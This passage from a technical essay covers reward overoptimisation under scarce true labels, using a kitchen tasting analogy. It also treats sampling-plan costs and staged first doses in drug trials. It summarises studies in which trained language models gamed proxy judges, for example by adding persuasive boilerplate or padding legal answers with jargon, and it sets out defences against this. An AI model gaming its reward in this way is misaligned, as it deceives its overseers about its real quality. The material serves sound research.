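where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of outputs that suit a given request. The second limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs, and the labels carry no information about any others.

If every recipe suits every request, 50 comparisons limit the gain to 3.0 standard deviations and 5,000 limit it to 4.3. With 50 comparisons, allowing a divergence above about 4.6 can't raise the limit but gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. A kitchen with few labels should therefore stop training sooner. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model, the best true score closely followed the square root of log M, though log M fitted about as well in some tests.

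### Recent cases, and which errors cause the harm

The same rise and fall occurs when the proxy is a language model with a checklist. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, using a cheap judge that marked each answer against written criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much marked answers to a separate set of questions. On those questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%.

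As a remedy, they left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. This reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out.

Quality can also fall very early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 held-out examples dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy's score rose. By the end, the model's answers had more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. On a set of 320 examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only four improved.

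Choosing outputs by a faulty proxy does not always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same amount to every score and so still ranks all outputs correctly.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied which errors do matter. Common training methods raise the probability of outputs that score above the policy's average. In the simplest case, the strength of this push is

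probability of the output × (its score − the average score).

Suppose a system writes recipes for a bad stew 50% of the time, a decent one 45% of the time and an excellent one 5% of the time, with scores of 2, 6 and 9. The average score is 4.15. Training pushes the probability of each stew up or down by its frequency times the difference between its score and the average. The push is 0.83 for the decent stew and 0.24 for the excellent one, so training at first mostly makes the decent stew more common. If a faulty proxy gives the decent stew only 2 points, its push becomes slightly negative and the excellent stew's push rises to 0.33. This error helps because it keeps the system from learning to produce mostly decent stews instead of excellent ones.

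Wrong scores do little harm if the system almost never makes the dish, or if the dish scores below average anyway and isn't the best one. The harmful error is a high score for a bad dish, especially one the system often makes. Staff checking a proxy should therefore pay particular attention to common dishes with high predicted scores. The theory covers a simplified policy answering a single request. When Shang and colleagues used it to evaluate real reward models, their measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

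### Anchoring a judge with a few true answers

Mixing a few true labels in with the predicted ones can sometimes prevent the collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The model made several attempts at each problem and was then asked whether each answer was correct. The reward for each attempt was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "yes".

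Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in a comparison run with true answers. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to persuade the judge with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Adding judges didn't prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four different models, which made the reward smoother, but the model being trained still learned to produce empty arguments that most of the judges accepted.

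They then gave the judge the true answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of them and declined only slightly with answers to 1%.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose the model stops solving problems and relies on persuasion, which raises the judge's probability of "yes" from 90% to 99% when the judge can't see the answer. That adds 0.095 to the reward per problem, or 9.4 over 99 problems. On the hundredth problem, the judge sees the answer, and its probability of "yes" drops from 90% to 0.001%. That lowers the reward by 11.4, more than persuasion added on the other 99.

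A ten-point taste score has no such steep penalty. If caramel colouring raises the predicted scores of 99 pies by half a point each, the total gain is 49.5 points, while a taster can take at most ten points off the hundredth pie. A kitchen shouldn't expect the same effect from tasting 1% of its dishes unless it gives those tastings extra weight.

### Filling in the missing scores

Researchers can also train a model on the true labels to predict the missing ones. In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had true answers for 20% of their training problems, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They linked each problem to the seven most similar ones and to earlier attempts at it. A neural network then used these links to predict whether each new attempt at an unlabelled problem was right.

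| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled 20% alone | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| The labelled 20%, with predictions for the rest | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| True answers for every problem | 70.5 | 79.1 |

Adding predictions helped the smaller model more than the larger one. When trained on the labelled problems alone, the smaller model reached 89% of the score it got with all the answers, and predictions raised this to 96.6%. For the larger model, they raised the figure from 95.6% to 97.3%.

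Accurate predictions may also explain less of the improvement than the table suggests. When Luo and colleagues flipped half of the smaller model's predicted scores at random, which left no information in them, the final result dropped by only 1.0 point. The method had beaten training on the labelled problems alone by 5.4 points, so most of that lead apparently didn't depend on accurate predictions.

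However, flipping 90% of the predictions, which made most of them consistently wrong, lowered the result by 21 points. A policy that learned to exploit the predictor would also cause consistent errors, a risk that Luo and colleagues left for future work.

### Choosing which answers to buy

Wang and colleagues studied how a learner should choose which true answers to request within a 20% budget. Their model makes eight attempts at each problem. If the model has no true answer for a problem, the most common answer among the eight counts as correct. If that answer is wrong, training makes it more common, which makes the next vote worse.

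To decide which problems most need a true answer, they compare two sets of advantages. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and it determines how strongly training encourages that attempt. The advantage gap is the distance between the advantages that the true answer would give and those that the vote gives:

gap = √( Σ (true advantage − voted advantage)² ).

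Suppose five of the eight attempts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9. The vote rewards the five that answered 12. If the right answer is 15, training should instead discourage those five and encourage the two that answered 15, and the gap is 5.3. If no attempt is right, the true advantages are all zero and the gap is 2.8. Obtaining the true answer then prevents a harmful update but gives the model no correct attempt to learn from. If the vote is right, the gap is zero and obtaining the true answer would be a waste.

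Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers on the true answers they had already obtained. One predicts whether the vote is right, and the other predicts the gap if it is wrong. Their method, CARE, keeps the vote for the problems where it seems most reliable, obtains true answers where the expected gap is largest and discards the rest. For the two larger models, it kept the vote for 25% of the problems, obtained true answers for 20% and discarded 55%.

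The table gives average scores on six sets of competition mathematics problems, for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true answers chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% with the largest actual gap, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
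| CARE, 20% true answers | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Supplying true answers for randomly chosen problems was hardly better than supplying none. Many of the other problems were still labeled with wrong votes, and training still collapsed. In a preliminary test, random selection failed even when the researchers selected only from problems where the vote was wrong.

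Discarding doubtful votes was as important as choosing well which answers to obtain. Learners did better when they trained only on the answers they had obtained than when they also trained on votes for all the other problems, regardless of how they had chosen the answers. This also explains how CARE could beat a method that knew the actual gaps, since that method kept every remaining vote.

These results seem to conflict with those of Rentschler and Roberts, who needed true answers on only 1% to 10% of problems, but they probably faced a different failure. Their model could already solve most of its problems and collapsed when it learned to persuade the judge, which a few visible answers can expose. The competition problems were harder and many votes were simply mistaken, and a true answer to one hard problem does little to correct errors on another.

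### An answer can score many attempts, but a tasting can't

A learner can reuse the true answer to a mathematics problem for every attempt at that problem, including on later passes through the problems. Luo and colleagues trained for 410 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, or about 420,000 attempts. They scored about 84,000 of these against true answers, but needed only 1,108 answers because they used each one about 76 times on average.

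In the kitchen, a problem is a request, such as a vegetarian main course for a cold evening, and the eight attempts are eight different recipes. The staff learn little about the other seven by tasting one. With 1,108 tastings, they could score 0.26% of 420,000 recipes rather than 20%.

The table shows the difference for 100 requests with eight attempts each.

| | 20 mathematics answers | 20 tastings |
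|---|---|---|
| Attempts scored in one pass | 160 of 800 (20%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
| Complete groups of eight | 20 | 2 |
| Attempts scored in ten passes | 1,600 of 8,000 (20%) | 20 of 8,000 (0.25%) |

To match the mathematics learner over ten passes, the kitchen would need 1,600 tastings. At 25 a day, that takes 64 days.

Having 100 portions of each recipe doesn't solve this. The staff can reuse a score if the system writes exactly the same recipe again, but a system in training keeps writing new ones.

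Some requirements have reusable answers. If a dish must contain no nuts, cost less than $4 and take at most 40 minutes, a program can check every recipe against those limits before anyone cooks it. The staff should score these requirements separately and save the tastings for flavour.

Parts of the methods above also fail in the kitchen for other reasons. CARE relies on agreement between attempts, but eight different recipes have no majority answer. *MemReward*'s predictor learned from eight scored attempts for each known answer, and reproducing that would take almost 9,000 tastings.

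Comparing attempts in groups is a poor use of tastings. *ABC* (2026) points out that such methods need several fresh attempts at each request and learn nothing when all the rewards in a group are the same. If tasters only pass or fail a dish and 80% of dishes pass, then in groups of eight, all eight pass 17% of the time. If 95% pass, 66% of groups use up eight portions without teaching the system anything.

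### Designs that suit consumed outputs

A system can learn from a single scored output per request. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) builds on an old method that does this by scaling each update by the score minus a baseline. The best baseline is close to the average score the system would get on that request. If the system expects 6.5 for a vegetarian main course and the taster gives 7.3, training encourages that recipe with a strength of 0.8. Eight tastings can then cover eight requests instead of one. The baseline may come from an imperfect model, because subtracting it doesn't bias the updates as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which recipe the system wrote.

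The staff can also use a proxy for every recipe and correct it with tastings. This applies the idea of prediction-powered inference to each reward. If each dish has a probability q of being tasted, then

- an untasted dish receives its predicted score
- a tasted dish receives its predicted score plus (tasting score − predicted score) / q.

Suppose q is 10%, and pies with caramel colouring have a predicted score of 7.5 and a true score of 4. Nine pies in ten receive 7.5, and the tenth receives 7.5 − 35, or −27.5. The average is 4, the true score, so training no longer rewards the colouring.

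The disadvantage is that the correction adds noise to each reward. If the proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the added noise has a standard deviation of 1.8 points when q is 10% and 6 points when q is 1%. The system then needs many more dishes to distinguish a real improvement from noise. *ABC* uses learned predictions in a related way to reduce noise while keeping the updates right on average. The staff must choose the dishes at random, and the system must not be able to tell which ones they will taste.

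The published design closest to the kitchen's problem is SURE, from *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026). The experiments started with large records of simulated robots and mazes that contained no rewards. SURE obtains the reward for one recorded action at a time, keeps every reward it obtains, and uses them to train a reward model. That model scores the remaining actions, with a deduction where its predictions are uncertain, and the policy learns from all of the actions.

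SURE buys the reward with the highest value of

ρ × σ² / (1 + σ²),

where σ is the reward model's uncertainty and ρ is larger for actions that can lead to situations the current policy values highly. Uncertainty alone would waste labels on situations that a good policy never enters. The value estimates alone would concentrate labels where the reward model already expects success, which is misleading if the model is wrong.

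On four tasks, SURE needed labels for 0.15% to 3.17% of the recorded states to reach 95% of the performance possible with every label. On the three largest tasks, choosing states at random took roughly 10 to 19 times as many labels. The percentages are small partly because the records are large, and they amount to roughly 475 to 6,000 labels. A kitchen with 25 tastings a day would need 19 to 240 days to collect that many. Simulated rewards also lack the disagreements between tasters.

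To choose tastings this way, the kitchen has to cook the dishes and keep them, whereas a simulated action stays on record indefinitely. The staff could freeze one portion of each recipe, let the reward model identify the most useful portions at the end of the week, and taste only those. This works better for dishes that freeze well, such as stews, than for soufflés.

### Watching the gap between predicted and true scores

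Whatever design the kitchen uses, the staff need some tastings that aren't used in training. The dishes for these have to come from the current version of the policy, because older dishes can't show how the policy has learned to exploit the proxy. The staff choose the dishes at random and hide the scores from both the policy and the proxy.

At regular intervals, the staff compare those dishes' average predicted score with their average tasting score. The example below uses 20 new tastings at each check.

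| Updates to the policy | Predicted score | Tasting score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 1.6 |

Yang and colleagues recommend looking at how the gap changes, not at its size, because a proxy that always scores half a point too high produces a constant gap.

The staff can use the same limit of three standard errors as in their daily checks of the proxy. If the proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the gap can grow by 0.57 points from the first check before it reaches the limit. In the example, it passes the limit at update 15. From the tasting scores alone, the staff would have had no clear warning even at update 20. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.32 points, about as large as the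 fall from 6.9 to 6.6.

The right response depends on the tasting scores. If they are still clearly rising, the policy is improving, but by less than the proxy predicts. The staff can then taste more of the policy's current dishes, especially common ones with high predicted scores, and retrain the proxy on the new labels. If the tasting scores have levelled off or fallen, as in the example, the staff should stop training and return to the version from update 10. They can retrain the proxy before trying again.

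Retraining isn't a permanent solution. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), updating a reward model with fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but the gains shrink with each round. The staff must also replace any held-back tastings they use for retraining.

These checks require more new judgments in a kitchen than in a mathematics laboratory, which can test every version of a model on the same held-out problems. Luo and colleagues used 2,217 labelled problems to choose between versions, twice as many as they used for training. The kitchen needs 20 new tastings for each check, or 100 for the five checks in the table. Checking less often saves food but risks missing a turn as early as the one in the legal reasoning study.

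## Setting the budget and dividing it among its uses

The sampling plans described earlier start from a chosen risk, such as a 5% chance of accepting a bad lot. The staff can instead put a price on each kind of loss and look for the number of tastings that minimizes the total.

### What a plan costs

A sampling plan costs money in three ways. Tasters use up food and time, good lots are sometimes thrown away, and some bad portions still reach guests. *Least Cost Acceptance Sampling Plans for Destructive Testing* (1975) likewise adds the value of the destroyed units to the cost of sampling and testing.

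Suppose a portion sells for $8 and a taster's time costs $2, so each tasting costs $10. In 95% of lots, each portion has a 1% chance of being bad. In the other 5%, where something has gone wrong in the kitchen, the chance is 30%. The staff can't tell the two kinds of lot apart by looking. They taste n of the 100 portions in each lot, serve the rest if all n are good, and throw the rest away otherwise. For simplicity, assume that tasters never misjudge a portion.

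If serving a bad portion costs L and each portion in the lot is bad with probability p, an untasted portion costs on average

(1 − p)ⁿ × p × L + [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × 8.

The first part is the harm from serving the portion after a clean sample, and the second is the $8 lost when the staff throw it away. The staff average this loss over the two kinds of lot, multiply it by the 100 − n untasted portions and add $10 for each tasting. *Bayesian Single Sampling Acceptance Plans for Finite Lot Sizes* (Thyregod, 1971) also splits the cost into a charge for each tested unit and an expected loss for each untested one.

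With L at $600 and 11 tastings, an untasted portion costs $6.21 in an ordinary lot and $11.40 in a faulty one, or $6.47 on average. The 89 untasted portions cost $576 and the tastings $110, for a total of $686. The table gives figures for other sample sizes, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Tastings | Cost of tasting | Food thrown away | Harm from bad portions, at $600 each | Total at $600 | Total at $60 |
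|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $1,470 | $1,470 | $147 |
| 1 | $10 | $19 | $1,182 | $1,212 | $148 |
| 5 | $50 | $67 | $659 | $776 | $183 |
| 8 | $80 | $89 | $532 | $700 | $222 |
| 11 | $110 | $106 | $470 | $686 | $263 |
| 15 | $150 | $124 | $420 | $695 | $316 |
| 20 | $200 | $143 | $374 | $716 | $380 |
| 30 | $300 | $166 | $295 | $762 | $496 |

If a bad portion costs $60, enough for a refund and a free dessert, one tasting raises the total cost by 64 cents, and more tastings raise it further. If a bad portion costs $600, as it might at a wedding, 11 tastings are best, though any number from 9 to 15 comes within $9 of the minimum total cost.

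At $600 the staff could also throw away every lot untasted, at $800 per lot. That is cheaper than serving everything untasted, so the 11 tastings should be compared with throwing lots away, and they save $114 per lot. Even a warning light that perfectly identified the faulty lots would only reduce the total to $610, because most of the cost comes from the 1% of bad portions in ordinary lots.

### The value of one more tasting

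Decision theorists call the benefit of a sample the expected value of sample information. It is the expected loss from the best decision made without the results, minus the expected loss when the decision can depend on them. This excludes the cost of the sample itself.

In the $600 case, the best decision without results is to throw the food away, which costs $712 for the 89 untasted portions. With the results, those portions cost $576, so the sample is worth $136. The 11 tasted portions would have been thrown away anyway, so tasting them adds only $22 for the tasters' time, which leaves the $114 saving.

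The staff can find the best number of tastings by comparing the cost of each further tasting with what it saves. The eleventh tasting reduces the expected cost of each of the other 89 portions by 5.6 cents, a total saving of $4.96. Tasting the portion costs $10, but it would have cost $6.52 on average if left untasted, so the net cost is $3.48. The twelfth tasting saves $2.99 at a net cost of $3.53, so the staff should stop at 11.

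They can't find that point by starting from zero and stopping at the first tasting that isn't worth doing. Serving is worthwhile only if the expected fraction of bad portions is below 8 in 600, or 1.33%. After four clean tastings it is still 1.38%, so the staff would throw the lot away whatever the results, and the four tastings are worth nothing. After five clean tastings it is 1.27%, which is low enough to serve. Similarly, in Thyregod's numerical example, the expected loss per untested unit is the same after five tests as after four, but the sixth test cuts it by 19%.

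Discarding a lot after a single bad portion isn't the cheapest rule either. If one of the 11 portions tasted is bad, the probability that the lot is faulty is 4.7%, almost the same as before tasting. That is too high to serve the remaining portions, which would cost $14 each on average, but too low to discard them. If the staff taste another 11 and serve the last 78 only if all of those are good, the expected cost here falls from $712 to $613. Over all lots, the second sample lowers the average total cost from $686 to $676 and the share of ordinary lots discarded from 10.5% to 1.6%.

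### When a sample carries no information about the rest

The tastings in this example are useful only because there are two kinds of lot. In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood proved that if units fail independently at a fixed rate, the number of bad units in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot.

The proof is short. Let each of N units be bad with probability p, whatever happens to the others. The probability of finding r bad units in a sample of n and leaving y bad units in the rest is

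[C(n, r) × pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ] × [C(N − n, y) × pʸ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁿ⁻ʸ].

The second bracket doesn't contain r, so the distribution of y is the same however good or bad the sample was. If every lot had a bad rate of exactly 1%, the staff should expect 0.89 bad portions among the remaining 89, whether the sample contained no bad portions or three.

In *The Validity of Sampling Theory ... A Response*, Barnett (1991) corrected a magazine article that had wrongly concluded from this result that a buyer can learn nothing about a lot from a sample. Barnett pointed out that the lot includes the sample, so the number of bad units in the sample and the number in the whole lot have a correlation of √(n/N). For 11 units out of 100, the correlation is 0.33, and a buyer who receives the whole lot can use it.

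This defence doesn't work for a kitchen. Barnett's buyer receives the tested units along with the rest, but a guest gets only the food the tasters left, and Mood's result holds in full for that food.

This result holds only if the rate is fixed and known. In the kitchen's case, 11 clean tastings lower the probability of a faulty lot from 5% to 0.12%, which changes the forecast for the other 89 portions. The result also fails if somebody knows the total number of bad portions in advance. For example, if exactly one portion is bad and a taster finds it, the rest must be good.

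### Deming's all-or-none rule

The quality engineer W. Edwards Deming turned the same reasoning into a rule for factories. *Calidad, productividad y competitividad* (Deming, 1989), the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, compares the fraction of bad parts a factory receives with k₁/k₂, where k₁ is the cost of inspecting a part and k₂ is the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The factory should inspect nothing if even the worst lot is below this break-even fraction, and everything if even the best lot is above it. For a stable process in which parts fail independently, only the average fraction of bad parts matters, and sampling is never the cheapest choice.

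SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats two of the book's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a television with a bad one, so its break-even fraction was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, but the company tested them all, wasting nearly $18 for every 60 circuits. A department store paid $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct an error later. Its break-even fraction was 0.05% and its error rate was 0.1%, so it was right to check every transaction.

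The rule assumes that a part which passes inspection can still go into the product, but a kitchen that tastes every portion has none left to serve. The kitchen's two extremes are to serve the whole lot untasted or to throw it all away, and the break-even fraction of bad portions is the $8 price of a portion divided by L. If the staff know the bad rate, they never need a taster, because tasting a portion costs $10 and throwing it away costs $8. Deming's remedy for destructive tests is to improve the process until nobody needs them.

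The usual reply is that people rarely know the rate. Tasting is worthwhile when lots might fall on either side of the break-even fraction and the staff can't tell which. With the kitchen's two kinds of lot, tasting is worthwhile when a bad portion costs between about $61 and $750. Below that range, faulty lots are too rare to be worth looking for. Above it, throwing everything away is cheaper than any zero-failure plan, and above $800 even an ordinary lot isn't worth serving.

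Deming accepts part of this reply. He warns that people who lack information should not adopt a policy of inspecting nothing, and he requires control charts, which are running records of quality over time, to show which side of the break-even point the lots fall on. For suppliers whose quality is unpredictable, he recommends rules by Joyce Orsini. Under these rules, if k₂ is between 10 and 1,000 times k₁, the factory tests 200 parts from each lot and inspects the rest if it finds a bad one. The kitchen's ratio is 60, so it would have to taste 200 portions, but it has only 100.

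In the manufacturing cases that Papadakis analysed, full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Deming saw full inspection as a temporary measure until the process improved, but in several of the cases improvement took a long time and the factories had to keep inspecting everything. A manufacturer whose tests destroy the product can't inspect everything while it waits for the process to improve.

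### How the best sample grows with the lot

A larger lot justifies more tests, because each result guides a decision about more units. Thyregod proved for a broad class of problems that the best sample size never falls as the lot grows. Hald (1978) showed in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* that, for producers who know their costs and the usual spread of quality, how fast it rises depends on how quality varies between lots.

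If normal lots all have the same bad rate, and the test only has to catch lots that are distinctly worse, the best sample size grows with the logarithm of the lot size. The probability of confusing the two kinds of lot falls exponentially with the number of tests, so a much larger lot needs only a few more. The kitchen's case is similar. If a bad portion costs $600 and the kitchen uses the best single-sample plan for each lot size, it should taste 11 portions out of 100, about 30 out of 1,000 and about 44 out of 10,000. For the larger lots, the best plans also allow two or three bad portions in the sample.

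If bad rates vary smoothly from lot to lot, many lots lie close to the break-even fraction, and the staff need far more tests to sort those correctly. The expected loss per untested unit then falls only in proportion to 1/n. For large lots, with a test as the unit of cost, the total is roughly

n + a × N/n,

where a depends on the costs and the spread of quality. The minimum is at n = √(a × N), where the tests cost as much as the wrong decisions. Thyregod's example follows this pattern approximately. His table of losses implies a best sample of 12 for a lot of 100 and 18 for a lot of 200.

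In another of Hald's cases, the producer must also keep the consumer's risk fixed at some stated quality, and the best sample size grows as N to the power of 2/3. In another, the producer only has to keep the average quality of everything it ships above a limit, and the best sample size levels off at a maximum as the lots get larger.

Drug makers have long used a square-root rule of their own, testing √N + 1 units from a lot of N. PharmTech (2009) defends the rule as statistically valid because it gives nearly the same sample sizes as one level of a published standard. Hald's analysis supports a square root only under particular conditions, and even then the multiplier depends on the costs. For a lot of 100 portions the rule gives 11, which happens to be right if a bad portion costs $600. If a bad portion costs $60, the rule would waste $116 per lot.

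### Protection against lots that nobody expected

A plan that minimises cost is only as good as its assumptions about which lots can occur. *A Bayesian risk-based approach to the design of single-sampling plans for attributes* (2024) objects that work of this kind concentrates on complicated cost functions and overlooks the risks of wrong decisions. Under the kitchen's plan, for example, a lot with 30% bad portions has a 2% chance of passing 11 tastings, but one with 10% bad has a 31% chance. The calculation left out lots with 10% bad because the staff had assumed they never occur.

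Hald expects every process to go wrong sooner or later in ways its records don't cover. He therefore sets a limit on risk first, then chooses the cheapest plan that meets it. If the staff want lots with 10% bad portions to pass no more than 10% of the time, they need to taste 22 portions from each lot and pass it only if all 22 are good. On the original assumptions, this raises the cost per lot from $686 to $725.

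Hald also found that the choice of model matters more than exact figures. In one of his cases, a sample half or twice the best size is still about 88% efficient, so the avoidable costs are at most about 14% above their minimum. The staff can therefore work with rough cost estimates, but they should think hard about what kinds of bad lot might turn up.

### Dividing the tastings among release, calibration and learning

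Besides deciding on release, the staff need tastings to get true labels for correcting the proxy and training the policy. The benefits of these uses last for different lengths of time. A release tasting helps with the other portions of one lot tonight. A correction to the proxy helps until the camera, the recipes or the policy changes. An improvement to the policy helps with every portion that it or its successors cook.

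This can justify tastings that cost more than they save that night. If each bad portion costs $60, the staff should not taste any portions just to decide which to release. Suppose they still taste 25 a day for a month to train the policy. At a net cost of $8.53 per tasting, the month costs about $6,400. If the trained policy then cooks 500 portions a day for six months, the tastings recover that cost by making each portion worth about seven cents more.

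At $600, improvement is worth even more. If the kitchen cut the rate of bad portions in ordinary lots from 1% to 0.5%, it would save about $250 per lot, more than twice what the 11 tastings save. The staff won't find such a rare fault quickly by tasting alone, so they would also have to study process records such as oven temperatures.

One random tasting can serve all three purposes. The taster records whether the portion is acceptable, which decides release, and scores it out of ten. The score can correct the proxy's predictions or help train the policy. The staff must decide beforehand which scores to train on and which to keep for correcting the proxy, but they can use every portion for the release decision.

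Tastings chosen for what the system would learn from them are harder to share between uses. If the staff pick the plates whose proxy scores are least certain, they will probably taste more strange and disappointing food than guests would get. The average score will then be too low, and the fraction of bad portions too high.

### Weighting tastings by their chance of selection

The staff can correct this bias if they choose plates at random with unequal chances and record each plate's chance of selection. They divide each score by that chance, add up the results and divide by the total number of plates. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

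Suppose there are six pies and the staff can taste two. The proxy's predictions are uncertain for pies A and B and fairly certain for the other four, so the staff draw one pie at random from A and B, and one from the rest.

| Pie | True score | Chance of selection | Score divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1/2 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 1/2 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 1/4 | 24 |
| D | 7 | 1/4 | 28 |
| E | 7 | 1/4 | 28 |
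| F | 8 | 1/4 | 32 |

The true average is 6. If the staff draw A and F, the plain average of the two scores is 5.5 and the weighted estimate is (6 + 32)/6, or about 6.3. If they draw B and C, the plain average is again 5.5 and the weighted estimate is (10 + 24)/6, or about 5.7. Over all eight possible pairs, the plain averages have a mean of 5.5, half a point too low, while the weighted estimates have a mean of exactly 6.

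The method works because a pie with a one-in-four chance of being tasted is missed three times, on average, for each time it is tasted, so counting its score four times makes up for the misses. The method fails if any pie has no chance of being tasted. If the staff always taste A and B, no weighting can recover the scores of the other four. Very small chances are also a problem, because a pie that scores 8 and had a 1 in 50 chance counts as 400 and can dominate the estimate. The staff should therefore give every pie a reasonable minimum chance, or keep a separate random sample for averages and use the chosen pies only for training.

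### One day in the kitchen

The plan below is for a wedding with five recipes of 100 portions each, where a bad portion costs $600. It keeps the random and chosen tastings separate so that nobody has to calculate weights during service.

The evening before, the developers freeze the policy. The staff write down what counts as a bad portion and who decides when tasters disagree. Once the food is on plates, they draw 22 plate numbers at random for each recipe. They give the first 11 plates to the tasters and hold the other 11 in reserve.

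| Tastings | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random, first eight plates of each recipe | 40 | Release, and training the policy and the proxy |
| Random, next three plates of each recipe | 15 | Release, and checking the proxy; never used in training |
| Chosen, one plate of each recipe | 5 | Training the proxy, on the plate whose score it finds hardest to predict |
| Reserve, 11 plates of any recipe with one bad portion | about 5 on average | Release |

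The total is about 65 tastings, or 13% of the food. About 92% of these, all but the five chosen plates, are random because release requires a random sample and the other uses can share it. The staff take the chosen plates from the 78 whose numbers they didn't draw.

For each lot, if none of the first 11 random plates is bad, the staff serve the rest. If two or more are bad, they throw the rest away. If exactly one is bad, they taste the 11 reserve plates and serve what remains only if all of those are good. They also taste the reserve plates if a deliberately chosen plate is bad, since they can hardly ignore a bad plate just because it wasn't picked at random.

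The staff should finish tasting the first 11 plates even after a second bad one, provided the food is safe to taste. Wald's test would stop as soon as the verdict was certain, but the lot will be thrown away anyway, so each further tasting costs only $2 of the taster's time. These tastings are also the cheapest way to get examples of bad food for checking the proxy. Without them, the staff would check it mostly on good lots.

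Suppose three recipes pass, the curry has one bad portion and then 11 good ones, and the stew has two bad portions among its first four. The tasters eat 71 portions, the staff throw away 88 portions of stew, and 341 portions go to guests. The staff leave the curry's second sample out of the day's average scores because they took it only after finding a bad portion.

About 3.5 of the 341 portions served are likely to be bad, costing about $2,100. Nearly all of these come from the ordinary 1% rate, and this plan can't remove them.

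Four events should lead to more tasting.

- **One bad portion in a lot's first sample.** The staff taste that lot's reserve plates. This second chance is riskier if their assumptions are wrong, because it raises the probability that a lot with 10% bad portions passes from 31% to 43%.
- **A new policy, supplier or oven.** The old estimates no longer apply, so for the first few days the staff taste all 22 plates of each recipe and serve it only if every one is good.
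- **Two discarded lots on the same day.** If the estimates are right, this happens by chance about one day in 28. The staff should look for a cause and taste 22 plates per recipe until they find it.
- **A shift in the proxy's errors.** If its errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average error on the 15 held-back plates should stay within 0.46 points of its usual value. A sudden half-point shift has a 59% chance of crossing that limit on the first day. The staff then recalculate the correction from new random tastings and stop training on predicted scores until they have done so.

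## Judging actions that can be taken only once

The order to empty the cold store after a power cut is given only once, so there is no lot to sample, as there is with 100 portions of a wedding dish. The staff learn the result only after they have made the decision, and they may not learn it even then, because once the food is thrown away, nobody finds out whether it would have made a guest ill. The discarded food can't go back on the menu, and *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible step can limit every later correction.

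If the system refused any action whose result it has never seen, as the cautious policy for hidden rewards does, it would in this case leave doubtful food on the shelves. The supervisor therefore still has to judge the order in advance.

### Doing a small part first

Some actions can be divided. Staff have to carry the crates out of the cold store one at a time anyway, so they can open the first few and measure the temperature in the middle of each before they throw away the rest. They should pick those first few at random, because the crates by the door warm up first.

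Drug trials in people use the same idea, partly because a trial that didn't use it seriously harmed its participants. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Six received the drug and two a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that the men received their infusions ten minutes apart. The earliest severe headache began 50 minutes after an infusion, by which time nearly all the men had received theirs. Within 16 hours, all six who had received the drug were critically ill. All of them survived, two after long stays in intensive care.

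All six men had back pain within 95 minutes of their infusions. If the staff had given the drug to one man first and waited two hours, they would have seen the first symptoms. If they had waited a day, they would have known that the drug was dangerous, and one man would have become ill instead of six.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) found that the regulator's medical assessor had not questioned the interval between doses. The company's application had mentioned the kind of immune reaction that occurred, but an immunologist's supporting letter called the risk low. An expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person and leaving time for reactions to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*.

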